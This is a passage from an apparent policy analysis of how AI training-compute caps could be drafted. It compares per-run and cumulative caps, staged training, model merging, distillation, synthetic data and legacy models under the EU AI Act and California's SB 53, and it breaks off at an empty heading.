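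Some evidence suggests that too much pre-training can make a model worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the model improved with more pre-training. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on an instruction-following test than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about as well as the one trained on 1.5 trillion. Springer and colleagues attribute this to models becoming more sensitive to changes in their parameters. In smaller models they trained for the study, the same amount of random noise in the parameters did more damage the longer the model had been trained.

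If every model deteriorated this way, adding more runs would eventually make a model worse. OLMo-1B began to deteriorate only after about 2,500 tokens per parameter, and Springer and colleagues saw no deterioration in a model with 7 billion parameters at up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter. A developer could train a large model in many successive runs of 10^24 FLOP before reaching either ratio.

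### Ten stages of 10^24 FLOP

A scaling law can give a rough idea of what a developer would gain. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for their 2022 study of how best to divide compute between parameters and data, usually called the Chinchilla study after its largest model. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found mistakes in the original fit and recalculated it from 240 of the results:

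L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and tokens. The first number is the loss that no amount of training removes. The other two terms make up the reducible loss: one shrinks as the model gets larger, and the other shrinks as it is trained on more data. The fit implies that about 20 tokens per parameter is the most efficient ratio.

At that ratio, C = 6ND becomes C = 120N², so 10^24 FLOP is enough to train a model with 91 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens. Its reducible loss is 0.1425, the sum of a parameter term of 0.0743 and a data term of 0.0682. Suppose the developer trains the same model for nine more stages of 10^24 FLOP each, reaching 10^25 FLOP and 18.3 trillion tokens. The data term falls to 0.0294 and the parameter term stays the same, for a total of 0.1037.

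A single run of 10^25 FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter would instead produce a model with 289 billion parameters and a reducible loss of 0.0498 + 0.0448 = 0.0946. The ten stages therefore achieve this share of the possible improvement:

(0.1425 − 0.1037) / (0.1425 − 0.0946) = 0.81

The ten-stage model is as good as one from a single well-proportioned run of about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, six times the limit. The missing fifth is due to keeping a model size that suited the first stage, not to stopping and restarting training.

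A developer who planned ahead could recover it by starting with the larger model:

| Model | Total compute (FLOP) | Tokens | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 billion parameters, first stage | 10^24 | 1.8 trillion | 0.143 |
| 91 billion parameters, ten stages | 10^25 | 18.3 trillion | 0.104 |
| 289 billion parameters, first stage | 10^24 | 0.58 trillion | 0.154 |
| 289 billion parameters, ten stages | 10^25 | 5.8 trillion | 0.095 |

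After one stage, the larger model performs worse than the smaller one because it has seen only two tokens per parameter. It catches up by the end of the third stage, and after ten it matches a model trained in a single run. It also needs less than a third as much data as the smaller model. Training the larger model is clearly the better way to defeat a per-run cap, although the developer doesn't get a good model from the first stage and has to run a bigger one afterwards.

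All of these figures assume that resuming training does not raise the loss. If the smaller model's loss ended up 0.02 higher after its ten stages, the gap Ibrahim and colleagues found between two runs and one, its reducible loss would be 0.124, no better than that of a single run of about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. A small lasting increase could therefore remove most of the advantage, and nobody has shown whether such increases would accumulate over nine restarts. However, their gap came from re-warming the learning rate and changing datasets, and a developer can avoid both. Losses measured on different collections of text are also not strictly comparable.

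Data may be a more serious constraint. The formula treats every token as equally useful, so the smaller model would need 18.3 trillion tokens of consistent quality. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, says leading models are trained on around 15 trillion tokens and cites an estimate of around 300 trillion for the world's entire stock. Enough text exists, but much of it may not be worth training on. Repeating data is an alternative. In one of Liew and Kato's tests on enlarged models, reusing the old data in the second stage worked about as well as using new data from the same source.

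The calculation also extrapolates well beyond the experiments behind it. The Chinchilla models had at most about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, while the ten-stage model has nearly six times as many parameters and 37 times as many tokens. The coefficients are uncertain even within the original range. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 1293 for the coefficient of 2085.43. With the coefficients that Hoffmann and colleagues originally obtained, the ten-stage model would slightly outperform the single run. *Skaling* (2026), which proposes a different formula, reports less than half the error of the Chinchilla formula when predicting the effect of more data on one set of runs, but hardly any improvement for the most distant predictions. "About four fifths" is a reasonable estimate for the smaller model, but it would be unwise to write a law that depended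 on the figure being three quarters or nine tenths.

### Enlarging the model between stages

A developer who started with the smaller model can enlarge it through model growth, also called model expansion, which keeps some of what the smaller model has learned. Liew and Kato tried two methods. Stacking copies the network's layers and places the copies on top of the originals. Width expansion duplicates the units within each layer and divides their outgoing weights, so the larger network at first produces exactly the same outputs as the smaller one.

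Growing a model gives the next stage a head start that fades with further training. When Liew and Kato doubled a model from half a billion to a billion parameters by stacking, it initially did better than a billion-parameter model trained from scratch on the same number of tokens as the second stage. With enough tokens, the model trained from scratch overtook it. They estimate that for a model with 100 billion parameters, the two methods perform equally well when each stage has about 13 trillion tokens. A stage of 10^24 FLOP on a 91-billion-parameter model that has just doubled in size would use only 0.9 trillion tokens, so growth should still be the better choice, if an estimate from such small models holds at this scale.

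This comparison leaves out the first stage's compute because the developer already has the smaller model. A per-run cap leaves it out too, so the developer can grow the smaller model into a larger, partly trained one and then use a full 10^24 FLOP to train it further. A cumulative cap counts both stages, so growth helps only if it reduces the total compute.

Training in stages may well add up to one large run. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that expanding a model saves between 20% and 76% of the compute needed to train the larger one from scratch, and they recommend that regulators account for this saving when applying thresholds. At the upper end, a developer could produce the equivalent of a 4 × 10^24 FLOP model with slightly less than 10^24 FLOP, and neither a per-run nor a cumulative cap would prevent this without such an adjustment. The range is so wide that any fixed correction would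 often be badly wrong.

### Branches trained in parallel

A developer could also run stages in parallel by copying a checkpoint ten times, training each copy on different data, and combining the results, most simply by averaging the corresponding parameters. Ten branches of just under 10^24 FLOP each would add almost 10^25 FLOP in total, and with enough chips, training all ten would take no longer than training one.

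Combining the branches once, at the end, is not equivalent to training in sequence, because each branch has seen only a tenth of the new data and could not build on what the others learned. Averaging works best while the copies remain similar, and the longer they train apart, the less reason there is to expect a good model from the average. Hägele and colleagues tested a mild form of averaging, using successive checkpoints from one run, and found that it improved the model considerably but did not match a proper cooldown. Branches trained on different data differ much more than those checkpoints, so the ten-stage calculation does not apply to them.

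If the branches are combined often, they form one large run spread over several places. In DiLoCo, a method that Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, several groups of chips each train their own copy of the model for hundreds of steps, pool the changes, and begin again from the combined model. With eight groups, the result was as good as ordinary training on closely connected chips, although the groups communicated about 500 times less. If a law let the developer count each interval between exchanges as a separate run, every run would be tiny and a per-run cap would never apply. The definition of a training run therefore has to cover copies that exchange updates during training, and a cumulative cap needs a rule for how much compute the combined model inherits.

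### Models that companies have built in stages

Companies already continue training existing models on a large scale, for reasons unrelated to compute caps. The two kinds of cap would have applied differently to an early example from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Ibrahim and colleagues describe how DeepSeek took a checkpoint of its V2 model from before the learning rate had decayed and trained it on another 6 trillion tokens, with 30% replay. The result, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 (2024), was much better at writing code and kept most of its ability in ordinary language.

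DeepSeek-V2 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 21 billion of its parameters to process each token, so N in C = 6ND is 21 billion. The checkpoint had already been trained on 4.2 trillion tokens, so the two stages used about 5.3 × 10^23 and 7.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Each stage is below the illustrative limit of 10^24 FLOP, but together they come to 1.3 × 10^24, so a cumulative cap would have prohibited the model even though a plain per-run cap would have allowed it.

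Two later models show how much the size of a second stage can vary:

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens before | Further tokens | Compute before (FLOP) | Further compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (2025) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 0.84 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^23 |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | About 15 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 2.9 × 10^24 |

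The token counts come from the developers, and the compute is calculated with the same formula, excluding post-training. DeepSeek made V3.1 by continuing to pre-train its V3 model, mainly so it could handle longer documents. This added about 6% to the compute. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, made Kimi K2.5 by training Kimi K2's base model on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images, which nearly doubled the compute.

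These companies evidently thought a second stage was worth paying for. This is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, because no one trained the same models in a single run for comparison, and each company also changed the data between stages. But it does show that staged training works at much larger sizes than those in the experiments, and that a law aimed at it would affect ordinary commercial practice.

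### Reinforcement learning and total compute

The calculations so far all concern pre-training, where researchers have measured how loss falls with compute. Caputo objects that this relationship is becoming less relevant. Writing in early 2025, he cited reports that leading companies had been disappointed by their latest large pre-training runs, while "reasoning" systems, which work through a problem at length before answering, continued to improve. If capability comes increasingly from reinforcement learning and from computation during use, a model's total training compute may be a poor guide to what it can do, and ten further stages of pre-training might matter less than one good stage of reinforcement learning.

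Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a model given 100 to 1,000 times more compute at the time of use than would otherwise be efficient can usually match one trained with about 100 times more compute. Neither a per-run nor a cumulative cap on training includes compute at the time of use, unless the developer uses it to produce training data and the law counts it.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's research service, accept much of the objection, agreeing that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. But they argue that training compute is still the best available measure before a model is in use, because the alternatives do worse on qualities a regulator needs, such as being measurable in advance and open to outside checks. They recommend counting "all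 computation directly contributing to parameter updates" by default, which would include reinforcement learning. Lennart Heim, one of the four authors, had argued a year earlier, in work with Koessler, that a threshold should count only pre-training, though according to the study its authors do not necessarily agree with every claim in it.

A FLOP of reinforcement learning may affect a model differently from a FLOP of pre-training, even if both count toward the same total. If 10^23 FLOP of reinforcement learning improves a model more than the same amount of additional pre-training, a single total will understate how much two models differ when one has had more reinforcement learning. This supports a separate, lower limit on post-training, as in the MIRI draft, but that limit would have to apply to the sum of a model's post-training runs, for the same reason as before.

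The objection is stronger against compute caps in general than against cumulative caps. Someone who doubts that a model's total compute predicts its abilities should doubt even more that the size of its latest run does. For example, two models could each have just finished a reinforcement learning run of 5 × 10^22 FLOP, one starting from a base model pre-trained with 10^23 FLOP and the other from one pre-trained with 10^25 FLOP. A per-run cap would treat both runs the same.

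## Deciding what compute a model inherits

When a developer continues training a single checkpoint, its cumulative compute is the sum of the compute used in each run. But developers also average the weights of several models, train small models to imitate large ones, and train on text that other models wrote. For each of these methods, the drafter of a cap has to decide how much of the older models' compute counts toward the new model's total. This decision can matter more than the limit itself. The total for one fairly ordinary small model discussed below ranges from 4.8 × 10^23 to more than 10^26 FLOP, depending on the rule.

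### What existing laws count

Article 51(2) of the EU's AI Act sets the reporting threshold at 10^25 FLOP for "the cumulative amount of computation" used to train a model. The figure was unchanged in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which appears in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*.

Article 51 does not define the cumulative amount. The nearest thing to a definition is Recital 111. Recitals are explanatory notes at the front of the Act that help courts interpret it but create no duties. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, the total includes computation for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as generating synthetic data (training data produced by a model).

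Anyone who uses this wording in a cap should remove "prior to deployment", because companies often keep training a model after releasing it. A developer could release a model trained with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, train it with another 9 × 10^23 FLOP, and argue that the additional training doesn't count because it happened after deployment.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the EU AI Act. They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. As a general rule, developers should count all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". But to determine whether a model is general-purpose at all, for which the indicative threshold is 10^23 FLOP, they count only the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, so the same model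 can have two official totals.

California's Senate Bill 53, a transparency law signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This works well when one company does all the training, but it is harder to apply when several companies train a model in turn. Suppose one company trains a model, a second gives it a large amount of reinforcement learning, and a third fine-tunes the result. The third company must count the original run and its own fine-tuning, but it could argue that the words "the developer applies" exclude the second company's work. The clause also refers to a single original run, which does not fit a model made by averaging two others, and it has no rule for synthetic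 data or for models that imitate other models.

### Two tests for inclusion

Erben and colleagues propose that a computation counts if it either directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that are specific to that model and depend on its current state. They would include doubtful cases by default, because legislators cannot list every future training method.

The first question covers pre-training, fine-tuning and any other training whose effects remain in the final weights. The second covers material made specifically for one model, such as records of its own attempts at a task. An ordinary collection of text can be used to train any number of models, so Erben and colleagues treat producing it as separate from training.

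Their answers differ from the Commission's in several places:

| How the new model is built | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing from a checkpoint | The checkpoint's compute counts | The checkpoint's compute counts |
| Merging the weights of several models | Each distinct part counts once | Compute behind the combined weights counts |
| Assembling trained models into a mixture | Only the largest model's compute counts | Compute behind the combined weights counts |
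| Reinforcement learning | The model's attempts count | The model's attempts count |
| Imitating a teacher model | The teacher's outputs count, but its training does not | The teacher's outputs probably count, but its training does not |
| Training on text from another model | Generating the text does not count | Generating the text counts, unless the text is public |
| Abandoning an experiment | The experiment does not count | The experiment does not count |
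| Using several models side by side | Their compute is separate | No specific rule |

Erben and colleagues justify the exemption for abandoned experiments by arguing that experiments advance the field in general more than they improve one model. Under a cap, however, a developer could train twenty models from scratch with 9 × 10^23 FLOP each, release the best one, and report only 9 × 10^23 FLOP, even though the twenty runs used 1.8 × 10^25 in total. A drafter could accept the exemption anyway, because choosing the best of twenty models probably helps much less than training one model twenty times as long.

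The exemption should end if the developer later uses an abandoned model. For example, the abandoned model's compute should count if the developer averages its weights into the released model. Developers therefore need to keep records of abandoned models for as long as they keep the weights.

Developers can also reuse part of a model. In pruning, a developer deletes the less useful parameters and continues training the rest. The pruned model should inherit all of the original model's compute, because the whole run shaped the parameters that remain. If it inherited compute in proportion to the parameters it kept, a developer under a 10^24 FLOP cap could delete half the parameters of a model trained with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, inherit only 4.5 × 10^23, and have 5.5 × 10^23 left for further training instead of 10^23.

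### Counting each ancestor once

Merging requires more care than continuation because the parent models often share some of their training. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^23 FLOP and makes two copies. It trains one copy on code and the other on science, using 3 × 10^23 FLOP for each, and then averages their parameters into a single model. The averaging takes hardly any compute.

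The developer can record this lineage as a family tree in which each training run appears once:

| Model | Built from | New compute (FLOP) | Runs behind it | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Random parameters | 6 × 10^23 | Base | 6 × 10^23 |
| Code specialist | Base | 3 × 10^23 | Base, code | 9 × 10^23 |
| Science specialist | Base | 3 × 10^23 | Base, science | 9 × 10^23 |
| Merged model | Both specialists | Negligible | Base, code, science | 1.2 × 10^24 |

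To find a model's total, an official traces every line back to random parameters, lists the distinct runs along the way, and adds up their compute. For a merger of models A and B, where K is a model's total:

K(merged) = K(A) + K(B) − compute of the runs that A and B share

In the example, the total is 9 × 10^23 + 9 × 10^23 − 6 × 10^23 = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The merged model exceeds the limit of 10^24 FLOP, although both of its parents comply with it. Erben and colleagues recommend this method for merged models.

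Adding the parents' totals without the subtraction gives 1.8 × 10^24, which counts the base twice. The merged model is unlawful either way, but double counting can change the outcome in other cases. Suppose a developer averages three checkpoints from one run, saved at 7, 8 and 9 × 10^23 FLOP. Their totals add up to 2.4 × 10^24, but the developer has used only 9 × 10^23. A law that counted this way would needlessly prohibit checkpoint averaging, which is a routine technique.

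Another approach counts only the largest parent's total. The merger of the two specialists then counts as 9 × 10^23, which makes it lawful and leaves 10^23 for further training. A reasonable argument for this lenient count is that a strict one could overstate what a merged model can do and discourage a useful technique. Erben and colleagues note that merging generally yields diminishing returns for the compute invested, and that some companies already merge parallel training branches as standard practice.

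But a developer could exploit the largest-parent rule by adding more branches. With ten specialists instead of two, the distinct runs add up to 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, while the largest parent's total is still 9 × 10^23. The rule would work even less well for methods such as DiLoCo, in which groups of chips train separate copies and combine them repeatedly. If eight groups each used just under 10^24 FLOP and only one group counted, the developer could legally put almost 8 × 10^24 FLOP into one model.

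Erben and colleagues do recommend the largest-parent rule for one kind of combination, a mixture-of-experts model assembled from existing models. Such a model contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that chooses which experts process each token. In Branch-Train-MiX, which Meta researchers published in 2024, a developer trains copies of a base model on different subjects, turns parts of each copy into experts, averages the remaining parameters, and trains the combined model a little further so the router learns to choose between experts.

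If a developer combined ten models of 10^25 FLOP each in this way, Erben and colleagues would count 10^25 FLOP rather than the total of 10^26. They reason that the mixture mainly draws on abilities its components already have. They acknowledge that the rule could undercount compute if developers combined many models of similar size, and suggest that regulators reconsider it if that happens.

Under a ban, developers would have a strong reason to do that. Averaging the code and science specialists produces an unlawful model of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, while installing them as experts in a mixture produces a lawful one of 9 × 10^23 FLOP, plus whatever the router needs, even though the mixture preserves more of both specialists' weights. Counting distinct runs for mixtures as well would be more consistent. The European Commission comes close to this by including the compute used to produce any existing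 weights that a developer integrates into a new model.

If a law counts each training run only once, the record of a model's compute, its compute account, must list the individual runs, because totals don't show how much two parent models overlap. Two models of 9 × 10^23 FLOP might share almost all of their training runs or none, so a merger of them could inherit anything from about 9 × 10^23 to 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If the records are missing, an official could add the parents' full totals, which gives developers a reason to keep better records.

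### Attempts made during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model produces much of its own training material. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained to play the board game Go entirely through games against itself. Before each move, the program used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search through possible continuations. Training the network on that move took only about 10^11 FLOP. The search passes the second test because, although it did not change any parameters, it depended on the program's current ability and produced the examples from which the program learned.

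Leaving out search would make the count almost meaningless. For every FLOP counted, the developer could use another 540 on search, so a program that reported 10^24 FLOP could have used more than 5 × 10^26.

The difference is smaller for a language model. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the model trains once on everything it writes, generation accounts for about a quarter of the total. The share rises when a developer discards most of what the model writes. Suppose a model with 50 billion parameters writes a trillion tokens of attempted solutions and trains on the best tenth. Writing all the attempts takes 10^23 FLOP, while training on the selected ones takes 3 × 10^22.

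The Commission's guidelines count all the discarded attempts, for a total of 1.3 × 10^23. Erben and colleagues allow developers to exclude outputs that are never used to calculate a parameter update, which could reduce the total to 4 × 10^22. The Commission has the better argument, because the developer had to generate all the attempts to find the best ones.

It can also be unclear whether a model's answers are part of its training or a reusable dataset. Erben and colleagues examine Tülu 405B, a model from the research institute AllenAI that learned to prefer the better of two answers. Several models, including an earlier version of Tülu, wrote the answers, and another model graded them. Erben and colleagues exclude the compute for writing and grading because other developers could reuse the results. They include the compute the earlier version used to calculate how likely it was to give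 each answer, because those numbers are useful only for training Tülu 405B.

The distinction hardly matters in this case because the included computation is about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with roughly 4 × 10^25 for the whole model. But a developer under a cap could use the same reasoning to exclude much larger amounts. It could have a checkpoint write billions of attempted solutions, store them as a dataset, and claim that they no longer count because another company could use them. The Commission's rule is safer because it counts privately held training data whether or not the data could be reused.

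Many developers also train a reward model, a second model that scores the attempts. Erben and colleagues count the compute used for scoring, but not the compute used to train the reward model if that model stays fixed. They would count the training of both models if the two train together and each depends on the other's progress. The Commission excludes the training of reward models and other auxiliary models without making that distinction. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, criticises such omissions in an article written with staff from Google DeepMind. The article argues that the quality of the scores determines what a model learns, and that developers may use a great deal of compute to improve the scores.

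Even a complete count of training compute may understate how much reinforcement learning improves a model. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, after additional training that probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. The comparison is uncertain, because OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1 from GPT-4o, and o1 also used more compute to answer each question. If the estimate is roughly right, a developer with 10^23 FLOP left under a cap would do best to spend it on reinforcement learning. A drafter could count that compute more heavily toward the total, but nobody knows how much more heavily, which strengthens the case for a separate limit on post-training.

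### Learning from a larger model

In distillation, a developer trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. For each position in a text, the teacher calculates how likely every possible next token is, and the student learns to match those probabilities, which contain more information than the single token that comes next. In an early example cited by Epoch AI, DistilBERT retained 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the compute used to train the teacher.

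Epoch AI identifies three amounts of compute in distillation: training the student, running the teacher to produce its outputs, and training the teacher in the first place. Consider a student with 40 billion parameters that trains on 2 trillion tokens. Its teacher uses 200 billion parameters to process each token, and originally took 10^26 FLOP to train:

Student's training: 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 4.8 × 10^23

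Teacher's outputs: 2 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) = 8 × 10^23

The teacher only has to process the text, not learn from it, so its formula has a two in place of the six. The total depends on where the law stops counting:

| What counts | Total (FLOP) | Under a limit of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| The student's training | 4.8 × 10^23 | Allowed |
| The student's training and the teacher's outputs | 1.28 × 10^24 | Prohibited |
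| Both of these and the teacher's training | About 1.01 × 10^26 | Prohibited |

Epoch AI writes that when a student model is distilled from a teacher, current policies typically count only the compute used to train the student. This is the easiest rule to apply, since the student's developer needs no information about the teacher, which may belong to another company. But a developer can then transfer much of what a very large model has learned to a small one without counting any of the compute used to train the large model.

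Erben and colleagues would also count the teacher's outputs. The Commission probably would too, because the outputs contribute to the student's capabilities and are not among the Commission's exclusions. For the student in the example, each token would then count as 6.4 × 10^11 FLOP instead of 2.4 × 10^11. The developer could still train the student on about 1.56 trillion tokens before reaching the limit, only 22% fewer than planned. Counting the outputs therefore restricts distillation but is far from preventing it.

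Developers could also avoid the count by having the teacher write ordinary text instead of supplying probabilities. Erben and colleagues treat that text as synthetic data and do not count it. The student's total would return to 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, although it would still be learning from the same teacher. Probabilities usually teach a student more per token, but the saving in counted compute could easily outweigh that loss.

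Also counting the teacher's training would close this gap. Epoch AI argues that the teacher's compute largely determines what the student can learn, although its article does not propose a specific legal rule. A law that counted the teacher's compute would prohibit any student of a 10^26 FLOP teacher, however little compute the student's own training used. It would also prevent most lawful models from being used as teachers. If the teacher in the example had taken only 9 × 10^23 FLOP to train, the student's total would be 2.18 × 10^24 FLOP, still more than twice the limit.

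The Commission and Erben and colleagues both exclude the compute used to train a fixed teacher. Erben and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably convert the compute used for one model into the improvement it produces in another. Adding all of the teacher's compute also ignores how much the student learned. A model fine-tuned on a thousand of the teacher's answers would inherit 10^26 FLOP, the same as one trained on 2 trillion tokens from it. Text from chatbots is also common on the internet, so a strict rule could count almost every new language model as a descendant of the largest existing ones.

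A drafter can restrict distillation without counting the teacher's compute toward the student's total. Under the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, a model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. A pause could similarly prohibit developers from deliberately training on the outputs of models above the limit, with an exception for small amounts. Officials would find this hard to verify, since the outputs may be ordinary text, but the rule would address the concern that a model within the limit may acquire the abilities of one above it.

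### Text written by other models

By leaving out the generation of synthetic data, Erben and colleagues depart from Recital 111, as they acknowledge.

Erben and colleagues have practical reasons. An auditor may be unable to tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text, let alone which model wrote it. Even with perfect records, the compute behind an example depends on how many others the developer rejected. The preference dataset UltraFeedback contains answers from 17 models, many from companies that have not disclosed their compute. Erben and colleagues also want to treat companies that generate their own data the same as companies that buy it.

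Excluding the compute used to generate synthetic data can decide whether a model is lawful. Microsoft trained phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, on about 9.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 8.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that generating its synthetic data took about 25% as much compute as pre-training, and describes this as a relatively extreme case. Adding 25% gives 1.03 × 10^24 FLOP, so a model like phi-4 would slightly exceed a 10^24 FLOP cap, but only if generating synthetic data counted. The data came from GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI has not published, so Microsoft might not be able to calculate the total from its own records.

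The Commission takes a middle position, requiring developers to count the compute used to generate synthetic data unless the data is publicly accessible, since they may be unable to distinguish public synthetic data from other public text. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps 10, the compute for all 100 counts. This addresses the objection about rejected samples, but it requires records that a buyer of synthetic data would have to obtain from the seller.

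The exemption for public data is easier to abuse under a cap than under a reporting rule. A developer could generate a trillion tokens with a large model, publish them, and train on them without the compute used to generate them counting toward its cap. Publishing would also help its competitors, which might deter some companies. It would be less likely to deter a group of companies that agreed to publish data for one another, or a government that wanted to support its domestic developers.

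A drafter could limit the exemption to data that existed before the pause or that an unconnected party published. This would at least prevent a developer from making its own data exempt. Text that circulates widely online would still have to be exempt, because no one could trace it all.

### New lineages and groups of models

A developer who has nearly reached the limit can always start again with a new, randomly initialized model. That model inherits no compute through its weights, however many models the company has already trained, so it has the full 10^24 FLOP available.

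A company that trains a new model from scratch keeps what it learned from earlier ones. Its engineers may have found better training methods, prepared better data and learned which experiments fail. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, the low end of the range that Barnett cites, a new model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match one that would have needed 9 × 10^24 FLOP two years earlier. A cumulative cap limits the compute used to train any one set of weights, but a company can still make progress by repeatedly starting over.

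An older model can also help to train its replacement. Suppose a company trains a 91-billion-parameter model up to the limit of 10^24 FLOP, then uses it to write a trillion tokens for a new model of the same size. Generating them takes about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would not count this, so the new model could still train with the full 10^24. If the law counted generation, 8.2 × 10^23 would remain. Only a law that counted the older model's training would stop the company from repeating this with each new model, and it would also prohibit much ordinary use of synthetic data. It is less clear how much a model can learn from a predecessor of its own size than from a much larger teacher, so the advantage may be modest.

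The other way to get around a cumulative cap is to keep the models separate and use them as an ensemble, which sends a question to several models and selects or combines their answers. Erben and colleagues do not add up the members' compute, because using models together does not change their parameters. They argue that ensembles typically have no capabilities beyond those of their members, so an ensemble of models without dangerous abilities is unlikely to have dangerous abilities itself.

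That may be true of systems that only pick the best answer. It is less certain when one model plans a project, others carry out the parts, and another checks the results. Epoch AI points out that software and tools built around a model can greatly improve its performance without further training. OpenAI's o3, for example, performed significantly better with tools than without them. Other models can serve as tools in the same way.

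A rule could treat all the models in a commercial product as one model and add up their training compute, counting each run once. With the same base and ten specialists as before, the total would be 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the product would be unlawful. But the rule would also cover a writing program that used one company's model to draft text and another's to translate it, even if neither model had unusual abilities. The developer could also easily avoid the rule by selling the ten specialists separately, each with 9 × 10^23 FLOP counted against it, and leaving customers to connect them.

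## Models already over the limit

A cumulative cap of 10^24 FLOP would put nearly every leading AI model of 2026 over the limit on the day it took effect. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the cap. Training xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, took about 460 times the cap, by Epoch AI's estimate. Developers could keep using such models, because the cap applies only to training. But any further training would add to a total already over the limit, so a developer that found its model gave users instructions for making a poison could not train it to refuse.

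A per-run cap avoids this problem because it ignores earlier training. A cumulative cap needs a special rule for legacy models, which are those that already existed when the pause began. The drafter could freeze their weights, open their compute accounts with a starting balance of zero, allow a fixed amount of further training, or allow a share of the compute originally used. These treatments give very different results for R1 and for a model that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP:

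| Treatment | Further training for R1 (FLOP) | Further training for the larger model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the weights | None | None |
| Start the account at zero | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| Allow a fixed 10^23 | 10^23 (2.5% of the original) | 10^23 (0.02% of the original) |
| Allow one third of the original compute | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^26 |

### The number of models affected

Scher and colleagues estimated that between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Epoch AI's counts at other thresholds fit that range. It listed 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP and could not rule out another 22 that were probably below. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models likely to be above 10^23 FLOP. The number above 10^24 should lie between 33 and 324, and the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 100.

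The number of models over the limit has grown since. Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models, meaning state-of-the-art, highly cited or historically important ones, would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Neither projection uses the 10^24 threshold, but a regulator opening accounts in late 2026 should probably expect well over a hundred legacy models above the limit.

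The total also depends on what counts as a separate model. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one, because DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3, and it leaves out the many fine-tuned variants of Llama 3.1 405B. That is sensible for statistics, but lawmakers have to decide whether each variant gets its own allowance. If it does, a developer could make ten copies of a model, train each with 10^23 FLOP, and average them into one model with 10^24 FLOP of new training. The allowance should therefore cover all training in a model's lineage since the pause began, counting each run once, so that the merged model would be at ten times its allowance.

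### Freezing the weights or starting from zero

A freeze on further training is the easiest rule to write. Developers could still fix some faults by changing the instructions sent with each request or by filtering the model's answers, since neither changes the weights. This works less well for open models, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the instructions and filters.

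Governments would also struggle to enforce a freeze on open models. Scher and colleagues would allow groups of up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities, and 16 of them can perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week. Fine-tuning a downloaded model often takes far less than that. A freeze would make a lot of ordinary tinkering illegal, and officials would seldom detect it.

A legacy model with a starting balance of zero is treated as if its weights were random. The developer can then add 10^24 FLOP, the same amount anyone may use to train a new model. Officials don't need to know the model's history before the pause, which helps when the original developer has never published it.

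A company can still change an existing model a great deal with 10^24 FLOP. According to an estimate cited by Erben and colleagues, about 20% of R1's compute went into post-training, which mainly improved its reasoning. That is roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP. A company with a base model like V3 could therefore give it as much post-training as R1 received and stay within the law.

Starting the count from zero also fits poorly with the reason for choosing such a low limit. MIRI recommends keeping capabilities below the 2025 frontier as a precaution, because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model. A new model trained with 10^24 FLOP would probably be weaker than some existing models, but adding the same amount of training to the best existing model could make it more capable than any model tested so far. If so, legacy models need a tighter limit on new training than models built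 from scratch.

### A fixed allowance

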